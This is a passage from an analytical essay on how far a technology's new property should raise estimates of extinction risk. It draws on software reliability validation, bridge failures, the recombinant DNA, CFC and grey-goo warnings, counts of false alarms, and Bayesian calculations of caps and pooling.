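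Petroski later argued that two footbridges fulfilled the prediction instead. London's Millennium Bridge closed three days after it opened in 2000 because it swayed sideways, and a new bridge in Paris had done the same the year before. The mechanism fits, because the sideways push of people's steps had been unimportant in shorter, heavier footbridges. But neither bridge collapsed and neither was of the predicted type, so they fulfill the prediction only because he loosened it. The evidence supports the claim that a minor effect can become dominant as designs grow, but we can't infer from it how often this happens.

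### What failure-free operation can prove

Even when a design has not changed, a record of perfect operation supports much weaker claims than people expect. An often-quoted requirement for critical airliner equipment is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how long someone would have to watch a system to know that it met such a requirement.

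They assume that the system fails at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no opinion about the rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is then

t₀/(t₀ + t)

Sevilla and Erdil derived this formula for counting years, so a system again has even odds of lasting as long as it already has. Someone would have to watch it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before it had even odds of lasting another billion. With 1,000 copies running day and night, this would still take 114 years.

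An observer who already has an opinion can use a more general version:

((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

Here a and b describe the observer's earlier opinion. If a is 1, b works like a number of failure-free hours that the observer credits to the system before the test. After t₀ hours of testing without failure, the system has even odds of lasting another b + t₀ hours. Suppose the requirement is even odds of lasting a million hours and there is time to test for 1,000. The observer then has to start with a credit of 999,000 hours. The test supplies 0.1% of the confidence, and the rest comes from what the observer already believed.

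*Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (Loebl, 2013) describes a claim that Loebl reviewed for the US nuclear regulator between 2008 and 2010. A company wanted to use its software in new reactors on the grounds that it had run for four or five decades without a failure. One copy running for fifty years accumulates about 440,000 hours, which is less than 0.05% of a billion hours. That record is also weak evidence about how the software would perform in a new reactor if it would receive different inputs there. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

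Repairing faults as they appear doesn't remove the limit. In one command and control system, running the software almost twelve times as long in testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold, because testers found the frequent faults first and the rare ones remained. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, so engineers need a new period of failure-free operation before they can trust the repair.

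A developer might point instead to the track record of its methods. Littlewood and Strigini apply Laplace's rule to this record too. If a developer has made ten products and all were ultra-reliable, the rule gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one won't be. They consider even this optimistic, because the next product may be new in some important way, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are. For instance, they ask whether software that lands an aircraft is similar to software that controls it in flight.

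They accept that engineers can know more than they could learn from the hours alone. A mechanical engineer can test a part under loads heavier than it will ever carry, or change only a little of a trusted design at a time. Both methods assume that small changes have small effects. That assumption often fails for software, and it failed for the bridges too, where a long series of small changes led to a new type of behaviour.

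None of this shows that a system is dangerous. A flight computer may well meet its requirement even though nobody can prove it. In a 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini denied having set any fixed numerical ceiling and agreed that faster computers make much longer simulated tests possible. But the doubt then shifts to whether the simulation is accurate and the program that checks the results can be trusted. They also complained that, after twenty years, engineers still had little hard evidence that the practices in standards such as IEC 61508 make software more reliable.

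### What carries over to catastrophe

The three rules suggest how to respond sensibly to a claimed new property. A regulator who accepts that a feature is relevant asks for evidence about that feature and keeps relying on the old record for the parts that have not changed. The same approach works for a technology that some people fear could end humanity. If only one of the facts that kept earlier technologies safe no longer holds, the record is still some evidence about hazards that depend on the others. The regulator's doubt is also purely undercutting in Pollock's sense, because needing special conditions does not make an aircraft more likely to crash.

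The conditions for "proven in use" make a good checklist for anyone who cites a technology's safety record. They can ask whether people would have noticed the relevant failures, how much exposure the record covers, and whether the technology still has the form and surroundings in which it was safe. The bridges are a reason to also ask whether it is now operating at an untried scale.

The required level of safety is harder to transfer. The FAA can demand that a new feature be as safe as its existing regulations require, but nobody has a comparable standard for extinction. The estimate of about 1% from a hundred harmless technologies could not serve as one, since no regulator would accept that risk for an airliner.

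Regulators can also estimate failure rates by counting failures, which nobody can do for extinctions. Twin-engine airliners on routes up to three hours from an airport may have at most 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, so an engine model that just met the limit would have about five shutdowns in its first 250,000 engine-hours. Five shutdowns are enough to estimate a rate, and an aircraft can land on its other engine.

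All the failures in this section were local, and people learned from them. Engineers rebuilt the Tacoma Narrows Bridge with stiffening trusses, and surgeons could replace a failed hip, though the patient suffered. These cases therefore can't show how probable it is that a relevant new property leads to extinction, but they show that experienced people can misjudge which properties are relevant and often discover the mistake from the failure.

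When nobody can prove that a system is safe enough, Littlewood and Strigini see the choice as a political one about acceptable risk. Society can refuse the system, use it with limited confidence, or set a lower requirement, at least for its early years. A lower requirement at the start is reasonable for a new bridge or implant because early failures teach people how to improve later ones, but that justification doesn't apply if the first failure could kill everyone.

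## Comparing the claim with earlier warnings about new properties

In the bridge and hip cases, people trusted a design too much. People can also fear a new property that turns out to be harmless, so someone judging a new warning should ask how often earlier warnings of the same form were right. Recombinant DNA, chlorofluorocarbons and self-replicating nanomachines are useful comparisons because scientists named a property in each case and explained how it would do harm before anyone had observed the harm.

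### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers assemble from different sources, such as a virus and a bacterium. Its new property was that it could combine genes from species that seldom or never exchange them in nature.

*E. coli*, the bacterium in which biologists copied the DNA, caused concern because it also lives in the human gut. Researchers worried most about DNA that carried genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, or sequences from cancer-causing viruses, according to *Trust in Science*. They feared that bacteria with such DNA might escape from a laboratory, colonise people and spread.

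Nobody knew whether this could happen. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that the biochemist Paul Berg gave a talk at a summer school in Sicily in 1971 about joining DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. About eighty people then stayed up until midnight arguing about the hazards. The difficulty was that the obvious way to assess the danger of such organisms was to make some.

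In July 1974 Berg and others published a letter calling for a voluntary moratorium on two types of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, these were giving bacteria a type of resistance that their species lacked, and linking the genes of animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria carry. For other animal DNA, the letter asked only that researchers not undertake such work lightly. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

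In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on terms for resuming recombinant DNA research. One of their principles, quoted in *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them in 1978.

Tests and experience settled most of the dispute. The weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut. Researchers fed mice bacteria that carried the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, and the mice did not catch it. As the rules loosened, biologists did millions of experiments, and companies grew modified bacteria in large tanks to make insulin, without any documented harm to public health. There was still no disaster after the strict rules in force in 1977 had gone, so those rules cannot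 fully explain the safety record.

The broad warning was therefore mistaken, but a narrower one remains. Laboratories still restrict experiments that could make a dangerous pathogen worse, and biologists are now having a similar debate about mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

The new property of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) was that they reacted with almost nothing, which let them spread through the whole atmosphere. When they came into use around 1930, manufacturers considered this inertness a safety feature, and the chemist Thomas Midgley demonstrated it by inhaling a CFC and blowing out a candle with it.

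In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that the same inertness made CFCs dangerous. They proposed this mechanism:

1. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they last for decades and drift up to the stratosphere.
2. Ultraviolet light there splits chlorine atoms off them.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

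The chlorine is then free to react again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts.

Chemists could study these reactions in the laboratory, and the scientist James Lovelock had already found CFCs in the air over the Atlantic. (In 1973 he wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard.) But nobody had observed any loss of ozone due to CFCs, and forecasts of the eventual loss rose and fell as chemists revised the reaction rates. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear signal for action to 1974, but says people may have missed important earlier clues.

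The United States banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over one of their Antarctic stations had fallen by more than a third. No forecast had included such a hole. CFCs had caused it, but the 1974 mechanism left out the reactions responsible, which took place on the surfaces of icy clouds. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, in September 1987, while research aircraft were still taking measurements over Antarctica. The measurements showed high levels of chlorine monoxide where ozone was low, which convinced most of the remaining doubters.

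Molina and Rowland were right about the property and about chlorine, but they did not foresee where the worst damage would occur or how quickly. The forecasts understated the danger, so their errors were not a reason to discount the warning, though critics often treat errors of detail that way.

The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that action on CFCs from 1987 prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. The estimate depends on a model of what the atmosphere would have been like without the treaty. The ozone hole, which appeared before the treaty, is evidence that the warning was true whether or not that model is right.

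### Self-replicating nanomachines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined microscopic machines that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. The new property was reproduction, which living things already had but no machine did.

The danger came from exponential growth. Drexler supposed that a machine could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, one machine would have become 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. If nothing limited their growth, the copies would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. Drexler pointed out that machines in a bottle would run out of chemicals long before then. He was more worried about machines that could feed on the living world and outcompete bacteria and plants, a scenario that became known as "grey goo".

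Bacteria were proof that tiny self-copying machines are possible, but nobody knew how to build an artificial one. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's machines could not work, because their "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher (not the Freitas-Groff who collected base rates), accepted for the sake of argument that they could work and calculated how fast they could spread. Taking living matter apart releases heat, so fast replicators would be easy to detect. In 2000 he estimated that replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. That would give people some time to react, but they would still need a way to stop the machines.

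In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler himself argued that manufacturing with nanomachines does not require any that can reproduce on their own. A desktop factory could hold its machinery in place, supply it with materials and instructions, and even make the parts of another factory. Such machinery could not function outside the factory, so grey goo would not arise by accident. Someone could still design it on purpose, with great difficulty and little to gain, but Phoenix and Drexler thought other nanotechnology weapons were a more pressing concern.

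Nobody has built either the replicators or the factory, so no observation has settled this case, and the absence of grey goo is no evidence about how dangerous replicators would be. The 2004 answer, like the original warning, was an argument about designs on paper, but it changed the reason to expect that the technology would have the feared property. For any warning about an invention that doesn't exist yet, it is worth checking in the same way whether the invention's makers would need the dangerous property to get what they want.

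### How often health and environmental warnings were right

Three cases chosen because they are well known can't show how often such warnings are right. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports a larger count by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University. He took 31 public controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971, which another researcher had listed in a 1977 book, and used a generation of further evidence to judge whether the warnings were right. Eighteen of them, or 58%, were about real threats.

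Mazur also looked for signs, visible at the time, of whether a warning would prove true. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings that appeared on their own proved true more often than those issued when the news was already full of other health threats. The amount of publicity made no difference to whether a warning proved true. None of these signs is reliable for a single case. For example, Rachel Carson wrote about the pesticide DDT as a journalist and citizen, soon after a false alarm about cranberries, and Mazur still treats her warning as important.

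A larger review, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, appears to show a much lower rate of false alarms. It was published in 2013 in the European Environment Agency's second volume on early warnings. The editors of the first volume had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary but received no suitable ones, so Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a few books, including Mazur's and the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*.

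To count as false, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators must have acted against the suspected risk, and later science must have given at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk was not real. Hansen and Tickner sorted the 88 cases as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
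| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were food irradiation, an expected swine flu epidemic in 1976 and an expected return of Southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease, in 1971. Only saccharin and food irradiation involved fear of a technology. The list also included the destruction of the ozone layer because a 1994 book had dismissed it, but Hansen and Tickner classified it as a real risk.

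They conclude that false alarms are "few and far between". The result is good evidence against the view that these lists catalogue groundless fears, since 28 of the supposed errors were real risks. But it doesn't mean that only 4 in 88 warnings are wrong. Fears about the MMR vaccine were mistaken, and they are missing from the false alarms only because no government restricted the vaccine. That warning should count as false if the question is whether warnings are true, rather than whether regulators overreact. If all the unregulated and undecided cases were also false, 47 of the 88 warnings would be false, or just over half.

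The undecided group has probably shrunk since then. In 2024 a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer. Some of the cases classed as real risks are also open to dispute, such as monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators generally consider safe. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

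The sample is also biased in the other direction. The list includes only warnings that someone had called false alarms, so it was unlikely to include warnings that everybody accepts, such as those about smoking. A list of all warnings would presumably contain a larger share of true ones.

Neither count can be applied to warnings of extinction. A warning about a food additive is right if the additive makes some people ill, and many substances do that at a high enough dose. A warning of extinction is right only if the harm also reaches everyone and every attempt to stop it fails. Even the global cases among the 28 real risks, such as ozone loss, count as real because they do harm, whether or not they could end humanity. Even if 58% of health warnings are true, the share of extinction warnings that are true could still be tiny.

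Counting only extinction warnings would not solve the problem. Every extinction warning whose date has passed was wrong, but if one had been right, nobody would be here to count it. By Thomas's argument about survival, these failures are still evidence that true extinction warnings are rare. But there are few such warnings, and they include both vague prophecies and careful forecasts.

### The argument from failed predictions

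People who cite failed predictions usually name one or two and give no count. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns about AI, with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who warned of overpopulation. It quotes Ehrlich's forecast that "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come." Others cite old fears of coffee.

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander tries to work out how such an example could support a conclusion about AI. Taken literally, he says, it is no better than reasoning that because someone was once wrong to deny that halibut are fish, AI must be a fish. He considers several more charitable readings:

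- *Doomsday prophecies never come true.* Ehrlich did not predict that everyone would die, only that a great many people would, and events on that scale have happened, such as the Black Death and the Second World War.
- *Worriers can be wrong.* One example proves this, but it refutes only someone who claims to be absolutely certain of disaster, and few people do.
- *The example is a reminder of many others.* A listener who hears about coffee may also recall the panic over violent video games. The reminder is useful only if false alarms are more common than dangers that people ignored, which nobody using the argument has established.
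- *The example is one piece of evidence among many.* Its weight then depends on how the speaker found it. Someone who surveyed past fears without bias and happened on coffee has learned a little. Someone who went looking for a fear that came to nothing was bound to find one, so the example is worth almost nothing.

The last point is the most useful, and it applies to both sides. Alexander notices that he once approved of a similar argument from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Szilard thought of how to produce one. The story is a single example of a sceptic who was wrong, and Russell chose it because it suited his case.

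Landau-Taylor's history in Palladium improves on single examples by covering a century of popular fears. He finds none on this scale before 1914, though trains and factories had already transformed daily life. After the First World War, people expected some future weapon to destroy civilisation, and Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, thought it would be the bomber. After 1945, people attached their fears to particular technologies. They worried about radioactive fallout, then about overpopulation, pollution and resource depletion, and later about nuclear winter and global warming.

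He argues that each fear began when intellectuals described something that would be fatal if taken to an extreme. The public heard vivid versions in which this happened within a decade or two. After twenty or thirty years, people lost interest, though no one had refuted the original argument. If this is right, widespread fear has a Bayes factor close to 1.

Landau-Taylor's list doesn't justify the further conclusion that the dangers were imaginary. He writes that the normal operation of industry solved the problem of pollution, but also that most wealthy countries made companies install the equipment in the 1970s. He mentions the replacement of CFCs in the same passage. So some of the warnings he counts as failures helped prevent the harm. Nuclear winter differs from Ehrlich's famines because it is a forecast of what would follow a large nuclear war, and no such war has taken place to test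 it. Landau-Taylor criticises the climate models behind the forecast, which is a better objection than the time that has passed without a nuclear winter.

The disarmament campaigns of the 1930s failed, so the Second World War tested Baldwin's warning. Bombers destroyed whole districts of London, Dresden and Tokyo, as he had feared, but European civilisation survived. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7% of Europeans, roughly the same share as the seventeenth-century Thirty Years' War, and that new weapons such as tanks and aircraft caused less than a tenth of the deaths. He thinks Baldwin's generation correctly predicted how air war would be fought but overestimated what it would achieve.

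The 2025 essay *the doomers were right*, by algon33, makes much more of such partial successes. It concedes that past alarmists got many details wrong and often relied on a vague sense of dread. They predicted, for example, that coffee houses would destroy society rather than breed rebels. But some of the social disruption they feared did occur, though it was smaller and brought more benefits than they expected. Alexander makes the same point in a footnote, noting that kings and queens feared coffee houses would encourage revolution, and that people did use them to organise before the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

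These examples are a fair reply to the claim that alarmists are always wrong, but they are hand-picked, and the essay's standard is generous. A person who predicts the end of society and gets a revolution has identified a real effect but enormously exaggerated its size, and size matters most to someone worried about extinction. If anything, a record of correct mechanisms and exaggerated consequences is a reason to take the proposed mechanism seriously but doubt that it will kill everyone.

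### What a fair count would need

Precautions distort any count based only on outcomes. Suppose people issue 20 warnings, 10 of which are true. They act on 8 of the true ones and prevent the harm, so harm follows only 2 of the 20 warnings. Someone who knows only the outcomes will conclude that 18 of the warnings were false alarms, when only 10 were.

The opposite mistake is to credit precautions with preventing a disaster that was never going to happen. Anyone can defend a failed warning by claiming that it worked, so the claim needs evidence, which can come from people the precautions didn't reach. After a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at an American army base in 1976 and killed one, the government set out to vaccinate the whole population. It reached 40 million people out of about 200 million before suspending the programme over a rare nerve disease, which had by then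 killed six. The feared epidemic never came, but the vaccine can't be the reason, because most Americans had not received it and the strain did not reappear anywhere else in the world that winter either.

A fair count of warnings would therefore involve the following steps:

1. Collect every warning from a fixed period and set of publications, without regard to how it turned out. Mazur's count comes closest to this, but his source listed only public controversies, so it leaves out warnings that the press ignored.
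2. Write down what each warning claimed, including the property, the mechanism, the amount of harm, the date and any condition such as a nuclear war.
3. Judge these parts separately, and leave a forecast undecided if its condition or date has not arrived.
4. Record what people did in response, and check what happened in places that did nothing or after the precautions ended.

Grading the warnings by specificity prevents either side from counting a vague success or an exaggerated popular version as the original claim. The five warnings below differ a good deal when their parts are considered separately.

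| Warning | Did the mechanism work? | Was the harm as great as feared? | Could precautions explain the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Not in any known case | No | Not after the rules relaxed |
| CFCs | Yes, and also by an unforeseen route | Worse over Antarctica, limited elsewhere | Yes, for the harm avoided after 1987 |
| Self-replicating nanomachines | No test yet | No test yet | No, since nobody has built them |
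| Bombing of cities | Yes | No | No, since disarmament failed |
| Nuclear winter | No full-scale test | No test yet | Partly, if they helped prevent a war |

Nobody seems to have made such a count for warnings of extinction, and it would be hard to do well. Many forecasts would be undecided because their conditions were never met, and the effect of precautions would often be a matter of judgment. There would also be little to compare the forecasts with. Chemists could confirm the ozone warning once part of the harm had occurred, but researchers could confirm an extinction warning, if at all, only from evidence about the steps leading to extinction.

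## Working out how far the probability should move

The record of a hundred harmless technologies gives a starting estimate of 1/102, or 0.98%, for the risk of extinction. Someone who accepts that a technology's new property is relevant to extinction can adjust this estimate in two ways. They can treat the property as evidence that the technology is dangerous (a rebutting argument, in Pollock's terms) or as a reason to doubt that the record applies (an undercutting one). The two calculations need different inputs, and people who don't say which one they are doing can easily count the property twice.

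### The property as evidence of danger

When the evidence is that the technology has a certain property, the Bayes factor is

(share of dangerous technologies with the property) / (share of harmless technologies with the property)

Nobody knows the numerator, but it is a share, so it can't exceed 1. The factor therefore can't exceed 1 divided by the share of harmless technologies about which people could have said the same thing.

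Imagine 10,200 technologies, of which 100 are dangerous, in line with the estimate of 1/102. Suppose 80% of the harmless ones, or 8,080, have the property. Even if all 100 dangerous ones have it too, only 100 of the 8,180 technologies with the property are dangerous, so the risk is at most 1.2%. If only 5% of the harmless ones, or 505, have it, the risk is at most 100 in 605, or 16.5%.

| Share of harmless technologies with the property | Highest possible Bayes factor | Highest risk, starting from 1/102 | Highest risk, starting from 1 in 10,000 |
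|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.2% | 0.0125% |
| 50% | 2 | 1.9% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 5 | 4.7% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 20 | 16.5% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 49.8% | 1.0% |

The starting probability matters as much as the evidence. Evidence that multiplies the odds of disaster by about 11 raises a risk of 1/102 to 10%, but raises a risk of 1 in 10,000 to only about 0.1%. For a property to provide a factor of 11, at most 9% of harmless technologies can have it. Reaching 10% from 1 in 10,000 takes a factor of about 1,100, which requires that fewer than one harmless technology in a thousand has the property. A list of a hundred past technologies is far too short to establish that a property is that rare, so a factor of this size has to come from evidence about how the property would cause the disaster.

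### Why a high cap is not strong evidence

The cap is most useful against vague claims. "It is more powerful than anything before it" was true of a large share of past inventions when they were new, so it can barely raise our estimate of the risk. A critic can raise the cap by narrowing the description until few or no harmless technologies fit it, but this doesn't necessarily raise the factor itself.

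If none of the hundred technologies had a property, Laplace's rule estimates its share among harmless technologies at 1/102, which caps the factor at 102 and the risk at 50.2%. The same caps apply to a phone in a color that nobody has used before. But dangerous technologies are no more likely than harmless ones to be that color, so the actual factor is 1 and the color doesn't raise the risk.

Statisticians give similar warnings about bounds on the Bayes factor that they calculate from p-values, a common measure of how surprising a result would be if a hypothesis were true. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) points out that a high bound is harder to interpret than a low one, which proves the evidence is weak. *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities* (2024) gives an example in which a result is five standard deviations from what a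 hypothesis predicts, yet the likelihood ratio, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the result, slightly favors that hypothesis.

For technology, we have to estimate the top number, the share of dangerous technologies that would have the property, by argument, because nobody has a sample of technologies that caused extinction. It is probably below 1, because a technology could be dangerous for reasons unrelated to the property. If only half of dangerous technologies would have a property that 5% of harmless ones have, the factor is 10 rather than 20, and the risk is 9.0% rather than 16.5%.

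The bottom number depends on which technologies are in the record. Freitas-Groff, for example, counted only inventions he could tell a frightening story about, so someone who starts from his estimate can't raise it by telling such a story about a new invention.

Several properties together can justify a larger factor than a single property can, but their factors can be multiplied only if the properties are independent both among harmless technologies and among dangerous ones. Suppose two properties each have a factor of 5. If they are independent, the combined factor is 25, and the risk rises from 0.98% to 19.8%. If every technology with one also has the other, the second adds nothing and the risk rises only to 4.7%. "It spreads by copying itself" and "it spreads very fast" are closer to the second case. The same is true of a property and expert alarm caused by that property.

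### The property as a reason to doubt the record

The other calculation doesn't require any shares. Let w be the probability that the record applies to the new technology in spite of its new property. Let r be the risk if it does apply, and q the risk if it doesn't. The total risk is then

wr + (1 − w)q

With r at 1% and q at 20%, someone who is 90% sure the record applies gets 0.9% + 2%, or 2.9%. Someone who is 50% sure gets 0.5% + 10%, or 10.5%. The table gives the total for other values, with r still at 1%.

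| Probability that the record applies (w) | q = 0.1% | q = 1% | q = 20% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.91% | 1% | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.55% | 1% | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.19% | 1% | 18.1% | 45.1% |

If q is 1%, the total risk is 1% however much we trust the record, and if q is 0.1%, trusting the record less lowers the total. Novelty is at most a reason to lower w, and we can't work out how that changes the total without a value for q. Someone who says "this is unprecedented, so the risk must be high" has given a reason to lower w but has only assumed that q is high.

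One candidate for q is the probability the person would have assigned without the record. Someone who started from Laplace's assumption would go back to 50%. Someone who started from 1 in 1,000 would go back to 0.10%, barely more than the 0.09% they had reached with the record. The same discovery would alarm only the first person, and neither would have learned anything about the technology itself.

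### Risk estimates that may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use a formula of this form to assess scientific arguments that a catastrophe is very improbable. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose it puts that risk at one in a billion. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

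Mistakes are common enough for this to matter in practice. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7.

Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. One analysis put the risk that a collider on Long Island would produce a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere was 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom argued that the analysis had ignored observation selection effects. If Thomas is right that survival needs no such correction,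 the mistake was in their criticism, which would still be an example of a flawed published argument about the end of the world. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist later spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would produce a disastrous black hole. The chance of an error in such a calculation is so much larger than 10⁻⁴⁰ that the exact exponent hardly matters.

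Ord and colleagues agree that doubt about an argument can, in general, lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but they argue that if the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other estimate is higher. This reply applies only to versions of the argument from the record that claim a very low risk. Suppose the claimed risk is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the claim rests on a mistake and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The total risk is then 11 in a million, eleven times the claim. If the claimed risk is 1%, the same doubt lowers it very slightly, to 0.99%. People who cite the record of a hundred harmless technologies accurately are therefore much less exposed to this criticism than people who infer from it that the risk is negligible.

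Critics also object that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of a plausible way for a dropped pencil to do that, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two possibilities cancel out. The same applies to a technology that is merely new. People who oppose it need some account of how it could kill people before the possibility of error counts against using it.

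A defender can reduce the effect of possible mistakes by giving several independent arguments. Physicists did this for the risk from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. They argued first that any black holes would evaporate. They also argued that any that didn't evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, so the evidence from cosmic rays would apply to them. Finally, they argued that even stable, neutral black holes would either take longer than the Earth's lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 10 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is 1 in 1,000. Three arguments that all rely on the record of past technologies would not be independent.

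### How medical trials reuse old data

Statisticians who design medical trials face the same problem when they reuse results from patients in an earlier trial. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* describes the simplest solution. The designer states a probability that the new trial's control patients differ systematically from the earlier ones. That probability is the weight given to a Beta(1, 1) distribution, which is Laplace's starting assumption, and the earlier results get the remaining weight.

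*Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates* notes that the weight is difficult to choose because it depends on how relevant the investigators believe the old data to be. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026) summarizes a January 2026 draft guidance that covers this kind of borrowing. Under the guidance, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, companies would have to search systematically for all relevant data, including unfavorable studies. That would also be a good rule for people who cite past technologies.

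The method works better in medicine than it can for extinction, because a trial soon produces results from its own patients. If these conflict with the old data, the calculation automatically gives the old data less weight. The new results also quickly outweigh the Beta(1, 1) part, so it does little harm there, whereas nothing outweighs it in the case of extinction. Someone who is 90% sure that the record applies and uses Beta(1, 1) for the remainder gets 5.9%. Of that, 5 percentage points come from Beta(1, 1), a default that statisticians chose because it is vague.

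### Partial pooling across kinds of technology

So far the record has either applied or not. It is more realistic to suppose that past technologies tell us something about a new kind of technology, but less than they tell us about more of the same. Stan, a statistical programming project, distinguishes three ways to treat such data:

- *Complete pooling* assumes that every item has the same chance of the event. Laplace's rule does this when it gives 1/102 for any technology.
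- *No pooling* assumes that the items are unrelated. A new kind of technology then has no record at all, and Laplace's rule gives 1/2.
- *Partial pooling* gives each item its own chance but estimates from the data how similar the items are.

Baseball is the standard example. *Hierarchical Models* describes a 1975 analysis that predicted how well 18 players would bat for the rest of a season from their first 45 attempts each. Partial pooling pulls each player's estimate toward the average for all 18. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) explains that the size of the pull depends on how much data each group (here, each player) has and how much the groups differ.

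Suppose that the hundred harmless inventions belong to ten kinds of technology, with ten inventions in each, and that each kind is either safe, with no chance of catastrophe, or risky, with a 10% chance of catastrophe from each invention. Nobody knows what share of kinds are risky, and every share from 0 to 1 is equally probable at the start.

1. Before anyone looks at the record, half of kinds are expected to be risky, so the next technology has a 5% risk.
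2. Ten members of a risky kind would all be harmless 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of 10), so a harmless kind is only moderate evidence that the kind is safe.
3. All ten kinds have a clean record, which lowers the expected share of risky kinds to 12.8%. A technology of a new kind therefore has a risk of 1.3%.
4. An eleventh technology of a familiar kind also benefits from its own kind's record, and its risk is 0.5%.

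The record is useful even for a new kind, but more inventions of familiar kinds soon add little. If each kind had a hundred harmless members instead of ten, the record would contain a thousand technologies, and the risk for a familiar kind would be close to zero. The risk for a new kind would fall only from 1.3% to 0.8%, because there would still be only ten kinds. For a technology with a relevant new property, the number of different kinds that proved harmless is therefore more informative than the number of inventions.

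All of this assumes that the kinds are *exchangeable*, which means that before seeing any results, we have no reason to expect one kind to be riskier than another. A critic who names a relevant new property denies that. Partial pooling handles ordinary differences between technologies well, but if the critic is right, the new kind doesn't come from the same population as the other ten, and its risk is again an unknown q.

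### Counting the property twice

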